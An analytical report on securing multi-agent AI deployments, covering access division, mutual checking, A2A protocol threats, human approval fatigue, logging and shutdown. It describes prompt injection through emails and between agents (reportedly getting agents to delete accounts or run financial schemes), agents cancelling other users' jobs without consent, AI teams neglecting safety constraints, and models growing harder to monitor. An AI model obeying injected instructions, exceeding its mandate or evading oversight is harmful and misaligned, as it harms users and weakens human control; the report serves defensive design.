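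For the nightly stock check, a narrowly limited service account used by only one agent might provide nearly the same protection as delegation with much less administration. The extra work of delegation is easier to justify for the assistant, which works for many people with different permissions.

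## Whether more agents add safety or risk

Once agents have separate identities, an operator can divide one agent's work among several and give each only part of the original agent's access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, and also suggest having agents approve one another's riskier actions and check one another's outputs. But they warn that a single compromised agent can cause failures throughout a group by "exploiting trust and consensus mechanisms". OWASP's list also includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures.

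Dividing access among agents usually limits the damage from a failure, but dividing responsibility can make failures more likely because each agent may leave problems for another to handle. The conflict is smaller than it looks, since an operator can divide access without dividing responsibility.

### Dividing the access

The six agencies suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" but don't define them. If Priya asks the office assistant to move a meeting to whatever day the supplier prefers, the roles might work like this:

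1. The orchestrator receives her request and asks the reader for the supplier's preferred date. It can't open the mailbox or edit the calendar.
2. The reader searches the email thread and returns a date. It can't send or change anything.
3. The actuator moves the meeting and sends a standard notice. It never sees the supplier's email.

A hostile email would reach only the agent that reads email, which could at worst return the wrong date. This design is close to the dual LLM pattern, and its protection depends on what the reading agent may pass on. If that agent returns a summary in its own words, the summary could include an instruction from the email, which would then reach the agent that can act on it. Ordinary code should check that the reading agent returns only a date.

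The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want operators to prohibit unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a recorded "grant chain". For this request, the chain would show an investigator that Priya authorised the orchestrator, which authorised the actuator to edit one meeting for, say, five minutes. It wouldn't show that the date came from a misleading email, so the log also needs the messages between the agents.

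### How one failure spreads

In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a small flaw makes planning, retrieval and execution agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent and expose sensitive data. Fixing any one agent would leave most of the problem in place.

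Even without an attacker, errors accumulate along a chain of agents. If each of five agents independently introduces an error in 2% of tasks, and none catches another's errors, nearly 10% of tasks will contain an error.

Trust between agents makes this worse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that if one agent fully trusts another, compromising the second also endangers the first. An agent should therefore treat another agent's message as untrusted if that other agent has read outside text. Some agents may already be exploiting this kind of trust. In a public comment in March, FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute, cited analysts who had found deployed agents injecting prompts into other agents. Some of these prompts got the targeted agents to delete their own accounts or run financial manipulation schemes.

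Splitting a task can also hide its purpose, because a sub-agent that sees only its own harmless-looking part has little reason to refuse. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Jones and colleagues in which attackers combined individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither model could reliably complete alone.

### When agents check agents

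The six agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. The benefit depends on whether the approvers miss the same things.

Suppose three agents each miss one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, and any one of them can block the action, they will all miss it only one time in a thousand:

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001*

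If they all fail on the same cases, they will miss one in ten, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Between these extremes, let *m* be each checker's miss rate and *b* the share of cases that all of them miss because of a common blind spot. If their other errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a harmful action is

*b + (1 − b) × ((m − b) / (1 − b))³*

If *m* is 10% and *b* is 5%, the result is about 5%, or 50 times the rate for fully independent checkers. A fourth checker with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

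The voting rule matters too. If only two of three independent checkers must approve an action, harmful actions will get through 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all three must approve. Requiring all three is safer but causes more wrongful refusals. If each independently refuses 5% of legitimate requests, the three together will refuse about 14%. The agencies don't specify how many agents must agree.

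Copies of one model reading the same email are unlikely to be independent. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows how strongly a common input can align agents' choices. In its experiment, groups of nine agents chose between services. In some groups every agent saw the same random number, and in others each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same numbers overall, but groups did markedly better when their members saw different ones. The experiment tested allocation rather than checking, so it supports the point only indirectly.

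Using different models for the checkers may help, but many attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition also worked on other models. Giving the checkers different information is probably more useful. One checker could compare Priya's request with the proposed action without seeing the supplier's email. A rule in ordinary code, such as a list of permitted recipients, would fail in different ways from any model.

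Discussion among the checkers could make their judgments less independent. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams tended to average expert and non-expert views, especially as they grew, and that this averaging correlated with worse performance. Averaging also made the teams more robust to adversarial agents, so seeking consensus has some security value. But if only one checker detects an attack, it should be able to block the action without the others' agreement.

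### Teams in which nobody owns the result

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams achieved more of their business goals but complied less with the models' ethical specifications. Sub-agents focused on narrow problems and overlooked constraints on the whole task.

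In November, Srinivasan and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, investigated the cause. They asked either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight coders to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose test data that made it impossible to meet both targets, and measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught.

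With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

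The researchers then tried several ways of organising the team, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement.

| Change to the team | Result on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with two models |
| Review of each coder's work by a paired reviewer, other coders or the manager | Did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider safety |
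| Every coder told that they are personally responsible for safety | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably close the gap |
| A written safety specification from the manager | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
| One coder made safety lead, with authority to edit any file | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| Safety lead and written specification together | Matched the single agent's level of safety across the models |

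Each reviewer approved one piece of the software, and the review missed the harm, which came from how the finished software treated patients. The agencies' advice to have redundant agents validate each other's outputs could fail in the same way if each agent validates only a part.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. They didn't assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the difference,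 and that result was not statistically significant.

Another weakness is that software that treats every patient would get a perfect safety score. Some of the improvement comes from more cautious choices, which have higher costs, rather than from better software. Nobody attacked these teams, so the results provide little evidence about whether a safety lead would stop a hijacked agent.

The arrangement that worked best fits poorly with the principle of least privilege, because the safety lead could change anything in the shared workspace, and so could an attacker who hijacked the lead. An operator could instead let the lead test the whole product and block its release, but not edit other agents' work, though the study didn't test this. The lead probably needs at least the power to block release, because only reporting problems to a manager wasn't enough.

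### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studies agents that each serve a different user while drawing on the same limited resource. It compares these teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the share of the best achievable result, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who were booked in time, with the patient they displaced also rebooked.

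| Setting | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue of software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | A lead and a known order of priority (97%) |
| Clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | Firmer booking instructions (95.3%) |
| Group orders and bookings | Met a user's specific request about twice as often | | Software that blocks checkout until the agent has read its messages |

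In the computing task, many agents did nothing as teams grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted dropped from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an operator who looked only at total output might miss it. Limiting each agent to its own user's jobs would prevent the interference, though agents would then need another way to settle priorities.

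The group orders are the clearest evidence for enforcement outside the model. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but the request reached that agent's input before the purchase in only 47% to 67%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a software check that blocked the purchase while messages were unread, 73.1% met the request. The success rate was 45.5% when they reran the cases unchanged, and barely higher, at 47.4%, when they allowed only a lead agent to check out.

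In the computing task, a lead that only gave advice also did better than leaderless teams of every size. This arrangement makes one agent responsible for the common result while keeping each user's access separate. The results don't justify giving one coordinator everybody's access, because hijacking it would expose every user, and it would have to keep their permissions apart in a single conversation.

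### What Agent2Agent provides

Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange work. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. While MCP connects an agent to tools, A2A connects it to other agents. If Priya's assistant asks a supplier's agent to arrange a delivery, the exchange has three main steps:

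1. The assistant fetches the other agent's Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in.
2. It sends a message describing the job, and the two agents use a task number to keep track of it.
3. The supplier's agent reports progress or returns a result. If it needs more information, the assistant replies under the same task number.

In *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, a Cloud Security Alliance analysis, Huang and Habler (2025) looked for weaknesses in an early version of the protocol. They rated several threats as high risk, including forged Agent Cards, servers posing as trusted companies and hostile content inserted into messages. They recommended signing cards and messages, having both sides prove their identity, and consulting a trusted registry of agents.

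Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol, whose specification froze in March 2026, partly addresses this. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* calls it the first stable specification and lists signed Agent Cards among its features. A signature can show who issued a card and that nobody has altered it, but a dishonest supplier can sign a misleading description of its own agent. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, stresses that a card is not an authorisation decision. The operator still has to choose which cards to trust and which outside agents its own agents may reach.

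The protocol also leaves out information that the receiving agent may need. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company, describes using A2A to connect three specialist agents to an assistant. She found that A2A had no dedicated place to record who was asking, and provided too little information about an answer's sources for a second person to check it. Eon put the user's identity inside a conversation identifier, which worked because Eon controlled both ends of the connection. The supplier's agent in Priya's case could not be relied on to interpret that identifier correctly.

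Eon's assistant also uses each agent's description of its own skills to decide when to call it, which carries the same risk as persuasive tool descriptions. Eon added a setting that lets users call an agent by name but prevents the assistant from choosing it automatically. This setting would be a sensible default for agents from outside the company.

Old versions will remain in use for some time. Eon was still on version 0.3 in August, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the official developer kits can support both versions. Huang and Habler had warned that attackers might force agents to use a less secure version. An operator can reduce this risk by switching off version 0.3 once its partners have moved to version 1.0.

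### Limiting agents to intended channels

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA advised restricting agents to intended channels to prevent unauthorised coordination. The number of channels to monitor depends heavily on how the team is structured. Nine agents that can all message one another have 36 channels between them, but only eight are needed if one agent manages the other eight, all coders, and they message only the manager.

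However, cutting off all communication can be harmful. In the shared computing task, Opus 5 teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved only 7% of the best result, compared with 30% for teams that could. In the clinic, silent Opus 5 teams did better than talking ones (81.0% success against 69.5% on comparable runs), but they could still read and write shared patient notes.

Those notes were also a communication channel. Disabling chat does not confine agents to one channel if they can still communicate through a shared folder, calendar or memory. The inventory of channels should include every place where one agent can write and another can read. Approved channels still need content checks because they can carry false dates or hostile instructions. Agents also need at least one approved way to report problems outside their own tasks.

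### What the multi-agent overlay would need to decide

NIST will need to decide early whether to assess each agent or the whole team in its planned multi-agent overlay. An agent that reads email and another that edits a calendar might each look low-impact alone, but together they can let a stranger change the calendar by sending an email. Setting the impact level for the team and the permissions for each agent would avoid underestimating the combined risk.

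NIST will also have to decide whether an agent can serve as one of the two people who must approve chosen actions under control AC-3(2). Two copies of a model with the same input shouldn't count as two approvers. If the overlay allows agents to approve actions, it should specify how their inputs, models and credentials must differ, and whether one refusal stops an action.

Someone needs to be responsible for the agents' combined result. The overlay could require one agent to be named safety lead, but a person would still have to be accountable for the system. The overlay would also have to reconcile the lead's authority with AC-6 (least privilege) and define the system boundary when an outside agent joins through A2A.

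The decision about testing may be the most expensive. Results from Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that assessors should test the assembled team on the work it will do, since approving each agent separately could miss a large loss of safety. NIST would then have to specify in the overlay which changes require another test. A new model, a new agent or a new route between existing agents clearly should, but an orchestrator that creates sub-agents for every request may change its team many times a day. For such systems, NIST could require operators to test a fixed set of permitted team structures and block any others.

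## What human approval and monitoring can be relied on to do

Some harmful actions will get past the automatic checks no matter how an operator arranges its agents. Most guidance relies on people to catch these, either by approving actions beforehand or by noticing a problem in time to stop it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. This is sensible because an agent that has misunderstood its task is badly placed to judge whether someone should check it. The agencies also want agents to stop and consult a person when uncertain. This can supplement the required approvals but can't replace them, because an agent may be confident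 and wrong.

Other recommendations apply while the agent runs or afterwards. Agents shouldn't have write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. If an agent behaves unusually, monitoring should raise an alert or pause it, and the NCSC wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately. None of these measures can bring back an email the office assistant has already sent, so approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo.

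### Three levels of human involvement

Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three arrangements that the NCSC distinguishes. The table's last column is an inference from how much each arrangement leaves to software.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What the other controls have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves actions before they happen | Block each action until the person answers, and show exactly what it would do |
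| Human on the loop | Watches and can intervene | Slow the agent down, raise alerts promptly and stop it quickly |
| Human out of the loop | Reviews nothing while the agent works | Prevent unacceptable actions, stop the agent when something goes wrong and keep a full record |

Monitoring works only if the person watching can react before much damage occurs. Suppose the office assistant malfunctions and sends an email every two seconds. If an employee takes five minutes to see the alert, understand it and stop the assistant, 150 emails will have gone out. A mail system that allows the assistant ten emails an hour would limit the total to ten, even if the employee were away for an hour.

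An agent that would normally pause for human approval may have to shut down if nobody is there to respond. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example in the company's coding agent, where an automatic checker can approve or block riskier actions in place of the user. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software pauses the agent and asks a person what to do. If the agent is running without a screen for asking, the software ends the process.

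For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight alongside technically enforced controls, with named people or groups responsible for the agent's activity. According to Turner, it also suggests running early experiments during office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

An operator can choose a different level of oversight for each type of action. The office assistant could move internal meetings without review, send internal mail while someone monitors it, and wait for approval before writing to a supplier.

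### How well people review requests

Approval requests can become so frequent that people stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of them. It is more worrying that, in the company's figures on settings, about 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed, so users in those sessions weren't reviewing requests.

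To measure reviewers' errors, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later, which is good evidence that fatigue makes approval less reliable. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six even early on. Asking for approval less often would probably help, though testers might still miss most dangerous commands.

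The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the study to compare manual review with its own automatic checker, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The checker blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught only 6 that it had allowed. By these counts, requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the checker missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. A second reviewer adds little if it misses what the first one misses, as is also true when several agents check one another.

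Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using the checker. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted in a test, so it is not reliable enough to replace careful human review everywhere. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against replacing such review with it on high-stakes infrastructure.

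### A year of approval requests

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The agent could work freely inside fixed boundaries and had to ask only when it tried to cross them.

An example shows how much this could help one reviewer. It rests on these assumptions:

- The agent makes 400 requests a day for 250 working days, a total of 100,000 a year.
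- One request in a thousand is dangerous, so there are 100 dangerous requests a year, spread evenly through each day's requests.
- Reading a request properly takes 30 seconds.
- The reviewer catches 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 each day and 5% of the rest, a simplified version of the experimental results.
- The sandbox removes 84% of requests, but all the dangerous ones still reach the reviewer.

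The last row of the table assumes that the operator requires approval for only eight irreversible actions a day, that these include all the dangerous actions, and that the reviewer spends two minutes on each.

| Arrangement | Requests a day | Reading time a day | Dangerous requests caught in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 or 7 of 100 |
| Sandbox first | 64 | 32 minutes | 14 of 100 |
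| Irreversible actions only | 8 | 16 minutes | 17 of 100 |

Reducing the number of requests saves the reviewer a great deal of time, but at these catch rates it does much less for safety. The example understates the safety benefit of sandboxing, since a sandbox could also refuse many dangerous actions without asking anyone. It may also understate the benefit of the last arrangement, because a person who spends two minutes on each of eight important decisions may catch far more than 17%, though the experiment didn't test this.

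### The case for rare and specific approvals

Supporters of human approval can reply that Anthropic's results apply to software that keeps asking people about routine commands. Approval may still work if requests are rare and each describes a specific action that is hard to undo. For the office assistant, ordinary code could take an email's recipient, attachment and full text from the tool call itself and show them to the employee.

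Operators can reduce the number of approvals by making actions easier to undo. For example, a mail system could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a file store could keep deleted files for a month. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list reversibility after a task as one of their recommended control points.

Some evidence supports this reply. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently give a plan more thought, but they may reject one because it is inefficient or because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice danger. Human review also stopped every attack in the Progent tests, but those tests assumed a careful reviewer.

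Reversibility can also be hard to judge in advance. An employee can move a meeting back, but not if the supplier has already paid for a flight. The joint guidance's example of sending data out of the network is a problem for a research agent, because almost every web search does this and approving each one would again produce too many requests. The NCSC's suggestion is more practical: permit agreed connections automatically and require approval for any other communication.

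A trial in ordinary workplaces could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would occasionally insert a fake dangerous request among employees' real ones, with code ensuring that approving it did nothing. Some employees would see 5 requests a day, others 50 or 200. Some screens would show the raw command, and others would show its effect and whether anyone could undo it.

The researchers would measure how many planted requests employees refused, how many legitimate ones they refused by mistake, how long they took to decide and how often they turned off approval requests altogether. They should also run an automatic checker on the same requests and count the dangerous ones that only people caught. If people rarely caught anything the checker missed, human approval would add little except accountability.

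Reviewers would need to catch a high share of dangerous requests for operators to rely on the rare approvals. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss no more than 5% of dangerous requests, researchers would need to plant about 60 independent ones and have reviewers catch them all. They could send two to each of 30 employees over several months. If employees who saw five clear requests a day still caught only about 17% of the dangerous ones, operators would do better to replace those approvals with fixed limits wherever possible.

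### What a log needs to contain

Suppose the assistant sends a confidential file to a supplier and nobody knows why. An investigator would need:

- the original request, who made it and whose authority the assistant used
- everything in the model's input when it chose to send the file, including saved notes, and where each part came from
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools
- the exact tool call and what the mail system returned
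- the result of any policy check, and what any human approver saw
- messages between agents, if several took part
- records from outside the agent, such as network traffic.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover much of this list, recommending logs of prompts, tool calls, memory use, decisions and privilege changes, with one unified log for exchanges between agents. Turner reports that the NCSC also wants transcripts of the agent's work, access logs and network records from the sandbox. Model versions and what the approver saw on screen are also worth recording, because a later update could otherwise hide what the model was like or what the person agreed to.

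Volume is a problem partly because an agent's software often sends the model all the earlier text again at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 words, a log of every complete input will contain

*1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 words*

Only 20,000 of those words are new. Storing each addition once would make the log about 90% smaller, but investigators would need a reliable way to rebuild the input at each step. Long tasks make this harder because the software may condense earlier text to save space. The NCSC warns that condensing could remove important constraints. The log therefore has to record the condensed version too, or an investigator might assume that an instruction was still in the model's input after it had been removed.

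The cause of an incident is harder to find when an agent behaves differently each time. Models choose their output partly at random, and the mailbox or website the agent reads may have changed since the incident. If investigators repeat the request 20 times and the assistant sends the file twice, they learn that the mistake can happen again but not what led to it the first time, so they depend on the original record.

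The NCSC recommends making logs immutable where possible, so that nobody can alter them during or after an incident. An immutable log also preserves any false statements the agent makes, so its contents may still be wrong. Logs can contain copies of confidential messages, so the operator needs to restrict who can read them.

### Alerts and shutdown

Alerts can tire people out just as approval requests do. Anthropic tested its checker on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Suppose again that one action in a thousand is dangerous and the checker misses 17% of those. In 10,000 actions, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 40, so roughly five alerts in six would be false. Claude Code usually avoids sending these alerts to the user by returning the blocked action to the agent, which looks for a safer alternative. If an operator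 sends every alert to one employee, that person will probably start dismissing them.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee as several properties that make monitoring possible weaken. A monitor that worked on last year's model may therefore be less reliable on this year's. Whenever an operator changes the model, it should repeat the validation that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

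Shutdown is the last resort when approval and alerts have failed. The employee watching the office assistant should have permission to stop it without first finding a manager, because the delay could do more harm than an unnecessary interruption. Stopping the assistant should also revoke its credentials. Someone then has to check for half-finished work, such as a meeting the assistant cancelled but hadn't yet rebooked.

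People outside the organisation may notice a problem before its monitors do. The NCSC encourages operators to make agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing communications. A supplier who received a strange run of emails would then know whom to contact to have the agent stopped.
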